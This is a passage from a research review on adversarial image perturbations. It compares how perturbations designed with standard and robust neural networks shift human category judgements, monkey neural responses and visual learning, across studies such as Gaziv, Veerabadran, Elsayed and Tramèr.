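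Part of the gap between 19% and 64% may come from the neural classifiers. Blending a human face halfway with its closest monkey face changes it by a mean squared error of about 800 on average, yet the classifiers labelled only 10% of interpolated images with that much change as monkey faces. They apparently switched labels only on strong evidence. The monkeys saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds, which may also have contributed. The samples were also small. The pattern method's 64% comes from about 80 to 100 judgements, with four or five people judging each of 20 images.

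The other two changes were easier to produce, but they reveal less about the model because interpolation worked best in both. People categorized 77% of monkey faces as human after aligned interpolation. They categorized noise as a face 94% of the time after plain interpolation, and the neural classifiers did so 91% of the time after aligned interpolation. People readily see faces in random patterns, and these participants had been instructed to look for faces. Even at the smallest change, they reported a face in about 60% of the noise images from the most effective methods.

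The ensemble attack was generally ineffective on both people and neurons. At the largest change, the neural classifiers labelled 0.6% of its noise images as faces, compared with 0.4% of clean noise images. At the smallest change, people called about 15% of its noise images faces, the lowest rate of any method.

Images that fooled the neural classifiers also tended to fool people. At the largest change, the correlation across individual images was above 0.24 in all three directions, which was as high as the disagreement between individual observers allowed. The monkeys' face neurons therefore seem to be a reasonable stand-in for human judgement in this task, even though the success rates differed.

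### How much more change people needed than networks

Yuan and colleagues also estimated the mean squared error at which half the images would change category. The figures for people come from the most effective method in each direction, and those for networks come from white-box attacks on the 14-network ensemble.

| Change | People | Networks | Ratio in mean squared error | Ratio in $l_2$ length |
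|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 750 | 2.1 | 357 | 19 |
| Monkey face to human face | 550 | 4.3 | 128 | 11 |
| Brown noise to human face | about 70 | 5,310 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

The researchers describe the network thresholds for faces as more than 100 times lower than the primate ones. That is true of mean squared error, which grows with the square of the $l_2$ length. Measured by length, the changes people needed were 19 and 11 times as large as those the networks needed. The typical change per pixel value was about 27 and 23 grey levels for people, compared with 1.4 and 2.1 for networks.

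These ratios probably still exaggerate the difference, as the researchers acknowledge, because they could search the networks directly but not the people.

The last row reverses the pattern, with people needing about a ninth of the length that networks did. But the figure of 70 for people is extrapolated below the smallest change the team tested, and the networks' figure reflects a stricter criterion for success and a search that missed much smaller changes. The row shows that the size of the gap depends on the starting picture and the available answers, but not that networks are generally more robust to changes of this kind.

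### Nine categories and a better guide

Yuan and colleagues had used standard networks both in the ensemble and as the basis of their encoding model. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues described experiments that tested whether robust guide models could find smaller changes that alter what people report.

The participants were 119 people recruited online. On each trial, a picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 200 milliseconds. The participant then chose the best description from nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and participants had no time limit.

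People sometimes press a button without having paid attention. To correct for this, the researchers included ten trials per session with a plain blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person should never get wrong. Suppose someone answers at random on a share $\gamma$ of trials, and $\hat p$ is the measured rate at which they choose some category. With $N=9$ options, the corrected rate is

$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/N}{1-\gamma}.$$

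The average $\gamma$ was 4.9%, so the correction was usually small. A measured rate of 60%, for example, would become 62.5%.

For every starting photograph, the standard ResNet50 and the robust versions trained at budgets of 1, 3 and 10 each produced one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories.

With a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the robust network trained at a budget of 3 made people report a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives people's error rate as 11.6% on clean photographs and 13.4% with random noise of length 30.

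A perturbation could produce about the same 90% figure just by making the picture unrecognisable, since someone guessing among nine buttons would miss the original category 89% of the time. The targeted results rule this out as a full explanation, because at the same budget people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

A budget of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 20 grey levels per pixel value. Yuan and colleagues needed about 27 grey levels to turn half of their human faces into monkey faces, in a task with only two possible answers. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the robust guide model's perturbations had a larger effect with a smaller change.

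### Training budget, starting picture and viewing time

Training the guide model at a larger budget helped only up to a point. Gaziv and colleagues ranked the models by estimating the perturbation length at which people would choose the target category 10% of the time.

| Source of the perturbation | Length needed for 10% target reports |
|---|---|
| Robust network, trained at 3 | 9 |
| Robust network, trained at 10 | 11 |
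| Blend with a random photograph of the target | 47 |
| Robust network, trained at 1 | 196 |
| Standard network | not reached |

The paper says that this calculation covered lengths from 0 to 30, so the values of 47 and 196 must be rough extrapolations. The network trained at 10 was nearly as effective as the one trained at 3 for targeted changes, but less effective for untargeted ones. The researchers think there is a best training budget but did not try to find it. They tested only ResNet50s, so another architecture might do better.

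The effect did not depend much on where the starting picture came from. The target rate was 51% with photographs of the same nine categories from another source, and 55% with everyday photographs of arbitrary subjects. Pictures of pure random noise gave the highest rate, 70%. This fits the result for brown noise in Yuan and colleagues' study, since noise contains no other object for people to report. However, the researchers note that the altered noise often looked unconvincing for some target categories. People had only nine buttons to choose from, so a vague resemblance to a frog may have been enough for them to choose "frog".

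Gaziv and colleagues also tried targets for which the guide model had no category output, such as koala, octopus and zebra. They averaged the network's internal features over 60 photographs of each animal and searched for a perturbation that moved the starting picture's features toward that average. People usually chose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment. In another test, the researchers aimed for two categories at once, such as frog and bird. Ideally, each would get half the answers, and the method often came close enough for people to recognise both, but aiming for three categories was much harder.

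These perturbations changed the category people reported even when people had time to look, whereas many perturbations only bias people's choices slightly without changing the category they report. At a budget of 20, the untargeted effect was about the same when pictures were shown for 100 to 800 milliseconds, and at most modestly stronger at the shortest duration, 17 milliseconds.

To compare people with networks, Gaziv and colleagues used a second network of the same kind as the guide model, trained from a different random start. They had designed the perturbations without using this network or the human participants. People needed about twice the budget to show the same untargeted effect as the robust network trained at a budget of 3. This factor is much smaller than the factors of 19 and 11 from the face experiments, but the robust networks were harder to fool than standard ones, and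 their perturbations were much more effective on people.

The comparison still favours the perturbation's effect on the network, because perturbations should transfer more easily between two networks that share an architecture, training images and a training method than from a network to a person. If the guide model matched human vision as closely as it matches the other network, people might need less than twice the budget.

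### Has the picture itself changed?

If a perturbation turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, someone who answers "cat" has made no mistake. These results therefore don't necessarily show that people can be fooled, though they are often read that way. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how easily a perturbation can change what a picture depicts. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and a hermit crab with a strawberry. The changes had lengths of only 19 and 22, yet nobody would call the resulting images adversarial. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

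They define the true label $O(x)$ of an image as the one people give it, with a special value $\bot$ for images that people cannot label. For an image with original label $y$, the smallest change of category is then

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

A network makes an error if it changes its answer in response to a perturbation shorter than this length. Longer perturbations may change the correct answer, so a network that keeps its answer may be wrong.

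Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the latter kind of error by editing handwritten digits by hand until they looked like different digits, changing each pixel by at most 40% of the brightness range. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any change of that size. Its labels matched the judges' labels on only 12% of the edited digits. The guarantee was mathematically correct but relied on the assumption that the original labels still applied.

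Under this definition, people's answers determine a picture's category, so people as a group cannot be wrong about it. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues therefore measure how close a picture of one category lies to a picture of another. They give an upper limit on $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and a better guide model could lower that limit.

Tramèr and colleagues suggested that robust networks might automate such edits. Tsipras and others had already used one to turn small photographs of one category into another. So the same perturbation can count as a discovery about human vision in one paper and as a change of the true label in the other.

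### How far the interpolation baseline answers the objection

Gaziv and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues only as a special case. Their strongest evidence against the objection is a comparison with blending, which shows that the guide model did more than add a faint copy of the target. When they blended each starting picture with a random photograph of the target category, people chose the target no more often than for clean images, at any budget up to 30. With the guide model's perturbations, people chose the target up to 60% of the time.

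But blending is a weak baseline. At the typical distance between ImageNet photographs, a budget of 30 allows a blend with only 23% of the target photograph. Much of the change is to the background, which doesn't make the image look more like a cat or a frog. Yuan and colleagues made blending more effective by choosing the closest of 250 pictures and aligning it.

A person with an image editor would use the whole perturbation budget on the object. If the new pixel values differ from the old ones by a third of the brightness range, a perturbation of length 30 can replace a patch of about 52 by 52 pixels, or 5% of the picture. This would cover a small bird on a branch but not a dog that fills the frame. Tramèr and colleagues argue that any collection with small objects will contain pictures whose category a small perturbation can change. They are surely right, but their evidence for photographs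 is two examples, and they collected human judgements only for digits.

Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations worked on pictures from all nine categories and pushed each one toward all eight alternatives. Simple pasting is unlikely to have done this within the same budget. People also began to choose the target category at perturbation lengths well below 20. With the best guide model, they chose it 10% of the time at a length of 9. By comparison, 11.6% of their answers on clean photographs were wrong, which would give each alternative about 1.5% if the errors were evenly spread.

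However, the results for longer viewing support Tramèr and colleagues' interpretation. If people had misread the pictures, extra time should have helped them recover the original category, and it did not. At a budget of 30, many of the perturbed images probably do show the target category to any human observer.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that people make the same kind of mistake as networks, but not the finding that robust networks, unlike standard ones, can predict which small changes matter to people. It is still surprising that a picture most people would call a frog often lies much closer to a photograph of a dog than two unrelated photographs lie to each other.

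Researchers could ask skilled editors to make the same category changes within the same perturbation budget, to see whether the guide model finds anything that a person would not. They could also ask people to describe the perturbed images in their own words, without time pressure. If people who had pressed "frog" described a dog with odd markings, limiting them to nine buttons would have exaggerated the effect.

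### Using perturbations to help people learn

A guide model can also make the correct category easier to see. Gaziv and colleagues had mentioned that their method might speed up visual learning. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, tested this idea in *L-WISE* (2024).

The experiment used photographs of 16 familiar kinds of animal, each shown for only 17 milliseconds. A robust ResNet50 generated perturbations that raised its score for the correct animal. People identified 75% of the clean photographs correctly, and up to 84% of the enhanced ones at a perturbation budget of 20. The gains were larger for difficult photographs. Three standard tools that adjust contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they made larger changes to the photographs, with average lengths of 26 to 106.

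The objection about changed labels does not apply here, because the perturbation keeps the category the same. The result is therefore clearer evidence that the network's gradient points toward features that people use.

The network's score for the correct category also predicted which clean photographs people would find hard. Talbot and colleagues used both abilities to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue. For most groups, they replaced the category names with unrelated Greek ones so that nobody could guess from them.

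Participants trained on 128 pictures, with feedback after each answer. The researchers perturbed the first 16 pictures with a budget of 8, then halved the budget from block to block and used no perturbations in the last quarter of training. They also started with the easiest pictures and gradually added harder ones. Immediately after training, participants classified 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

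Compared with ordinary training, the combined method increased participants' margin over chance accuracy by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. For skin lesions, accuracy rose from 38% to 47%, where guessing gives 25%. Participants also finished the same number of training trials in 20% to 23% less time.

The team tested each of the two ingredients alone, with the training pictures either in the planned order or shuffled. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

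| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced pictures, fading to clean | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easy pictures, then harder ones | 49% | 44% |
| Easy and harder pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods together | 60% | 47% |

Perturbations alone produced most of the benefit, and they worked better when they faded over time. But choosing easier, unperturbed pictures helped about as much, even in shuffled order. Combining the two methods was not significantly more accurate than using either alone, though it saved more time. A teacher who can pick clear examples may therefore gain little accuracy from perturbing them.

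The method also has risks. Strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin pictures came from people with pale skin, so the perturbations could teach learners to recognise melanoma mainly on pale skin. The researchers call for more work before anyone uses the method in medical training. They tested people only right after training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

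### Pictures that divide people

Averages over many participants hide differences between them. Gaziv and colleagues left open which perturbations would work on everyone and which only on some people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, approached this question with pictures near a network's category boundary, where a slight change to the picture changes the network's classification. They suspected that people would disagree about which category such pictures belong to.

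Their pictures are not small perturbations of existing ones. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, creates each picture from scratch, while the gradients of one or two classifiers steer it. In the version with two classifiers, the search reduces

$$\mathcal L=H(p_1,q_1)+H(p_2,q_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifiers' category probabilities for the picture, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the desired ones, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two move apart. With $q_1$ set to "3" and $q_2$ to "7", the search finds a digit that one classifier reads as a 3 and the other as a 7. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like handwriting.

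The team collected 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 such digits. For about four-fifths of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits, though often most were for the same one. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as dividing people if it met this 80% threshold and each of the two digits received at least 10% of the answers. This is a loose standard because each picture had only about six answers, so one person choosing the other digit was enough to meet the 10% minimum.

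The researchers then trained networks on the whole group's answers, which improved predictions of people's answers by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and it helped for 241 of the 246 participants. People's readings of ambiguous digits therefore follow a largely shared pattern, with smaller individual differences that are consistent enough for a network to learn.

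Wei and colleagues tested whether they could exploit differences between individuals. In the laboratory, 18 people each classified 500 digits, and the researchers fitted a network to each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they then generated about 180 new images designed to look like one digit to one person and a different digit to the other.

The new pictures split the pairs only about 3 percentage points more often than the general set did, but the share of splits in the intended direction rose by about 12 points. That share would now be about 62% if pictures with no personal design split pairs equally often in either direction. Personal differences can therefore be predicted from a few hundred answers, but only weakly.

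Digits leave little room for disagreement. Wei and colleagues found similar results with natural photographs. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) aims to apply the method to facial expressions, which people from different cultures may read differently.

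## Small biases in human choice

Perturbations designed with standard networks rarely change the category people report, but they may still make one answer slightly more likely. To detect such a weak influence, experimenters need a task in which the picture's real category does not determine the answer. Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures so briefly that people made mistakes even on unperturbed ones. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, let people look at two nearly identical pictures for as long as they liked and choose between them.

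### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people. In each session, the participant chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers used ten standard networks at once to perturb pictures toward the wrong category of the pair, changing each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels. They kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. Yuan and colleagues later had little success with a similar ensemble.

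Because the eye resolves little fine detail away from the centre of gaze, the researchers put a simulated retina in front of each network. People sat $d=61$ centimetres from the screen, so a point at distance $\rho$ from the picture's centre lay at an angle of

$$\theta=\arctan(\rho/d),$$

or about 7 degrees at the middle of each edge. The finest separation the simulated eye could resolve was

$$r(\theta)=\min(\alpha\theta,\beta),$$

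with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ based on measurements of macaque vision. The simulated retina blurred away anything finer. The gradient passed through this blur, so the search gained nothing from changes that the blur would remove.

Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which limit further processing of the picture. Besides causing mistakes, the short display leaves little time for feedback within the visual system. Elsayed and colleagues expected this to make human vision more like their networks, which have no feedback, but that may be only partly true. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) concludes that people and networks differ in which pictures are hard for them, even at an early stage of processing.

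To make the control pictures, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. On two networks outside the ensemble, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

People also made more errors with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same data as their Experiment 1, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference, and a standardised effect size of 0.66. The interval is probably too narrow, because the test appears to treat the 91 combinations of person and category pair as independent, although they come from only 38 people. People were less accurate with the upright perturbations in only 61 of the 91 combinations.

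Elsayed and colleagues used trials on which both answers were wrong to test whether the upright perturbation caused more errors simply by hiding something important in the picture. For example, they might perturb an aeroplane toward "dog", by up to 40 grey levels, and then ask whether it was a cat or a dog. In all three category pairs, people chose the targeted answer significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Hiding part of an aeroplane would not favour "dog" over "cat", so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target.

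The researchers inspected the pictures and saw that the perturbations broke up or strengthened edges, altered textures and exploited dark regions, where small changes are easier to see. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a brain-imaging study, links such visible changes to the idea that perturbations sometimes add meaningful features of the target. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, the study also found that early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. The perturbations could not have a distinct effect on behaviour unless the brain differed in some such way in its response to them.

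Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would not be fooled, and suggested that feedback in the brain might protect them. The later team tested this by showing 50 people pictures of cats and dogs. Without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations, compared with 8.9% of the controls. This 4.6-point gap is within the range found with brief displays, so there is little sign that extra time removes the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the perturbations may have worked partly by obscuring the animal.

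### Why comparing two pictures exposes a weak signal

A person with time to study a photograph of an omelette will not call it a cat because of a faint perturbation. But if shown two versions of the photograph with different perturbations, that person can still say which looks more cat-like. Both versions look equally like an omelette, so only the perturbations can guide the choice.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly from one look to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The omelette lies 4 units below the level at which the person would answer "cat", and the perturbation raises it by 0.07. If the person has to name the picture, the perturbation produces about one extra "cat" answer in 100,000 trials. If the person compares it with a version that the perturbation has not raised, the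 probability of choosing the more cat-like one is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.07}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.52,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. The omelette's distance from the category boundary has dropped out of the calculation. A shift of two percentage points is still small, but a few thousand choices are enough to detect it.

Veerabadran and colleagues used this method in three online experiments. They designed the perturbations with six networks and limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. Because participants used their own screens, they also required the perturbations to work when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted. They often included the simulated retina, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, but could not detect a reliable benefit from it.

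| Experiment | Participants | Example of the two pictures | Bias toward the network's choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | A picture pushed toward "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | A picture pushed toward "cat", and the same picture pushed toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

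The bias is the number of percentage points above 50%, calculated across all four limits combined. It grew with perturbation size and was present for every target category in all three experiments.

### What each design rules out

In Experiment 2, participants answered the most natural question, such as which of two pictures of a cat looks more like a cat. But a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, or less cat-like by blurring it. People would then agree with the network without being sensitive to any of the more specific features it uses.

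In Experiment 3, the pictures did not belong to the target category, so the perturbation was less likely to have influenced choices by sharpening features already there. The comparison picture carried the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But people saw more distortion in the unmirrored versions, so they might have chosen the more distorted picture when they were unsure. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in a separate control and report that distortion did not explain the choices.

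Experiment 4 controlled for a preference for the more distorted picture. People saw the same kind of pair in separate blocks of trials, with a different question in each. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would agree with the network on "Which looks more cat-like?" and disagree on "Which looks more truck-like?", or the reverse, and would score 50% overall. A score above 50% means the answer depends on the question. The team also used the same number of ImageNet categories for each target, since ImageNet has 120 kinds of dog but only 7 kinds of bottle.

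The weakness of Experiment 4 is its strange questions. Neither picture shows a cat or a truck, so people may have interpreted the task in different ways. Different interpretations would probably add noise and weaken the effect, but it is hard to see how they could create a bias in the predicted direction.

Further checks ruled out some simpler explanations for the bias. People rarely misclassified single pictures, even at a perturbation limit of 16, so the perturbations had not turned the pictures into images of the target. The team also found no sign that the result came from a few unusual pictures or depended on conspicuous marks in plain areas such as the sky.

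### People at 52%, a network at 85%

When perturbations were limited to 2 grey levels, the smallest limit, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to design the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

The human result is statistically reliable because the experiment was large. Each person judged 96 pairs, presumably 24 at each limit, which gives about 9,300 choices at the smallest limit. With that many choices, guessing would typically produce a deviation from 50% of about half a percentage point. One person would have to judge about 2,400 pairs for a two-point shift to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

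Inattention explains little of the gap between people and the network. If people had guessed on a fifth of the trials, their score on the rest would have been 52.5%. The network had an advantage because networks trained on similar photographs tend to share weaknesses, but this is unlikely to account for a difference of 33 points.

The two percentages also describe different things. A network normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same pair, so its score is the share of pairs on which the perturbations worked. A person's answer can vary each time they see a pair, so the human average could come from a tiny bias on every pair or a larger bias on a few.

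The results for individual pictures do not fully settle this. Across pictures, the human bias correlated with that of a network outside the ensemble at 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. These correlations are low, but each picture received only about 24 judgements, so its measured bias had a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That much noise would make a stronger correlation look low. In a follow-up with other networks, some pictures influenced more than one group of participants, which suggests that at least part of the variation between pictures is real.

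### Convolution and self-attention

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked whether convolutional or self-attention networks produce perturbations that influence people more. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and combines their outputs over many layers, somewhat like the visual cortex. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every layer. This operation comes from language processing and wasn't designed to resemble the brain.

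The team trained an ensemble of convolutional networks and an ensemble of self-attention networks on the same photographs. The two ensembles had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3% and 86.6%. In a repeat of Experiment 4, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention ones. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

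Experiment 5 compared the two ensembles directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of the same picture, one perturbed by each ensemble toward the same category at a limit of 16, and chose the one that looked more like that category. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points, apparently measured from the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers connect this preference with edges and shape. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along contours already in the picture. In a standard test using images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the self-attention ensemble relied on shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional one 41.7%. People rely mainly on shape, which could explain the preference. But the difference in edges correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), accounting for less than 3% of the variation.

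If the perturbations differed only in how strongly they suggested the target, the repeat of Experiment 4 would predict a preference of about one point in the direct comparison, but the actual preference was roughly ten times as large. People may therefore have chosen partly by how clear or structured the added marks looked. Experiment 5 had no second question to expose such a strategy, although the team verified that the two sets of pictures had similar brightness and contrast. The perturbations may also have differed in size between the tests, which could explain part of the gap.

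Self-attention models are not generally closer to human judgement either. After accounting for the confidence of people and robust classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found a weak positive match for their two convolutional networks, but not for their two transformers, on pictures designed to make each network disagree with another model. This result does not contradict Experiment 5, which used different pictures and networks, but it suggests that the ranking depends on the pictures and the training.

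### Can people guess a machine's answer?

A related dispute is about pictures where the altered pattern is plainly visible. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. In several experiments, the pictures were abstract patterns that networks confidently labelled as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". In others, people saw altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in the corner, or computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

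Zhou and Firestone reported that people could generally guess the machine's answer. Even with 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance, and 90% did so when asked simply "What is this?"

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that these figures count the people who agreed with the machine, rather than how often they agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who matched the machine twice counted as agreeing with it. By that measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree too. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on as many as half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement from Zhou and Firestone's data.

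| Pictures and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: 8 pictures | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise: 2 labels | 73% | 50% |
| Altered objects: 2 labels | 60% | 50% |

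The dispute is mainly about why all of these averages are above chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used superficial features to eliminate poor answers. They tested this with ten of the patterns, offering four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the pattern, that fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, the other choices for a bright orange curve that the network labelled a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

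The choice of picture mattered just as much. For each of the same ten categories, an earlier group had picked the most and least convincing of five patterns that the network labelled with the same high confidence. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing patterns and below chance for the least convincing ones. For new noise patterns that Dujmović and colleagues generated, agreement was at chance. When people again had to choose among plausible labels, agreement was slightly below chance for patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks.

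Both teams' choice of competing labels affected how often people agreed with the network. Random wrong labels make the network's answer easy to find. But Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels that seemed to fit the picture, so people were likely to find them attractive too. Near-chance agreement on this deliberately hard test does not show that people and networks have nothing in common. The experiments do show that a feature such as an orange curve narrows the options for people, whereas a network can confidently choose one label out of 1,000.

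Forced choice adds another difficulty, since people must answer even when they recognise nothing, and their guesses can be correct by luck. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) addresses this with a "Cannot tell" button. Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues describe such an option.

### How guessing differs from being biased

Someone who guesses a machine's answer can reason about a visible pattern without seeing the object in it. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a network has no way to express this distinction. They also doubted that people could guess the answer for faint, noise-like perturbations, such as the one that makes a network label a panda a "gibbon". Their results and those of Dujmović and colleagues therefore cannot show whether a faint perturbation biases people looking at an ordinary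 photograph.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested this with perturbations much fainter than the patterns. In their tasks, the photograph's own category gave people no reason to prefer either picture. But participants had unlimited time and knew their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some may have seen only an omelette and still searched it for faint whiskers or wheels. Elsayed and colleagues showed their images briefly, which left less time for such reasoning, but they used much larger perturbations.

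### What a shift of two points means

The experiments measured people's choices, although *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes the finding for the public as an effect on human perception. A shift from 50% to 52% shows that a perturbation of 2 grey levels carries some information that both people and networks connect with the target category. It does not show that anyone saw a cat, or that people would name the photograph differently. Each person made only about 24 choices at that perturbation size, so chance alone makes individual scores vary by some 10 percentage points. This makes it hard to tell whether everyone has a slight bias or a minority has a larger one. When Wei and colleagues trained networks on one person's answers to ambiguous natural pictures, predictions for that person improved by only about 2 points, which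 suggests that individual differences in such judgements are modest.

The result does contradict the common assumption that changes this small have no effect on people. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples*, a study of defences for networks, assumes that perturbations of up to 2 levels hardly change brain activity. It calls them imperceptible partly because their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, is above 40 decibels. That ratio is

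$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change}},$$

so a change of at most 2 levels always scores at least 42 decibels. The perturbations that biased people's choices would therefore pass this test as well. People may fail to notice a perturbation and still be influenced by it.

A perturbation of 2 levels could also shift choices by more than two points. The networks that designed these perturbations were trained for accuracy, and Gaziv and colleagues found that, at larger limits, perturbations designed with robust guide models influence people far more. Nobody appears to have repeated Experiment 4 with a robust guide model at the same small limits. No independent laboratory seems to have directly replicated Experiments 2 to 4.

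## Whether brains and machines share the same vulnerability

Saying that brains and machines share a vulnerability can mean three things. The weakest claim is that brains are sensitive to some small perturbations. A stronger one is that brains are sensitive in the same directions as networks, so a perturbation designed to change a network's output tends to change a brain's response too. The strongest is that brains are as sensitive as networks, so perturbations of equal size have equally large effects. A weaker claim can be true when a stronger one is false. A brain might have weak spots that no network has, or it might share a network's weak spots but react to them far less.

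### The experiments on one scale

The table lists the main experiments that added perturbations to existing pictures, with lengths converted to the common scale. One row gives a white-box attack on networks for comparison.

| Experiment | Tested on | Guide model | $l_2$ length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 21 IT sites, one monkey | Robust | 1 to 10 | Firing changed at every site |
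| Guo and colleagues | People comparing two pictures | Robust | 1 | Change almost undetectable |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14 standard networks | The same networks | 2 to 3 | Half of the faces changed category |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | People choosing between two pictures | Standard | Up to 3 | 52% of choices as predicted |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | People choosing between two pictures | Standard | Up to 24 | Bias larger, still small |
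| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | People naming a category | Robust | 9 | 10% chose the target |
| Talbot and colleagues | People naming an animal | Robust | 20 | Accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 84% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | People naming a category | Robust | 30 | 60% chose the target |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | People naming a category | Standard | Up to 30 | Almost no effect |
| Yuan and colleagues | People judging faces | Best of several methods | 36 to 42 | Half of the faces changed category |
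| Yuan and colleagues | Face neurons, two monkeys | Best of several methods | 43 | About a fifth of human faces read as monkey |
| Elsayed and colleagues | People, brief display | Standard | Up to 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Prince and colleagues | 10 IT sites, two monkeys | Both kinds | No fixed budget | Robust model steered firing better |
| Wang | V3, V4 and IT, five monkeys | Ten networks | No fixed budget | Robust models steered firing consistently |
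| Gaziv and colleagues, 2025 | IT populations, three monkeys | Robust | No fixed budget | Population steered, with side effects |

The evidence is best for the weakest claim, that IT sites respond to small image changes. They respond to changes of length 1, and although only one monkey was measured at fixed budgets, experiments in other animals point the same way. Effects in people begin at larger sizes, with choices shifting slightly at lengths of up to 3 and category reports starting to change at around 9.

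*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues the opposite, that perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Whether this is right depends on the size of the perturbation. Research on robust ImageNet classifiers commonly uses an $l_2$ budget of 3 or a per-pixel limit of 4 grey levels, which allows an $l_2$ length of at most 6.1. At these sizes, no experiment in the table changed the category most people reported, but perturbations of length 30 made with robust guide models did.

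### What transfer shows about shared directions

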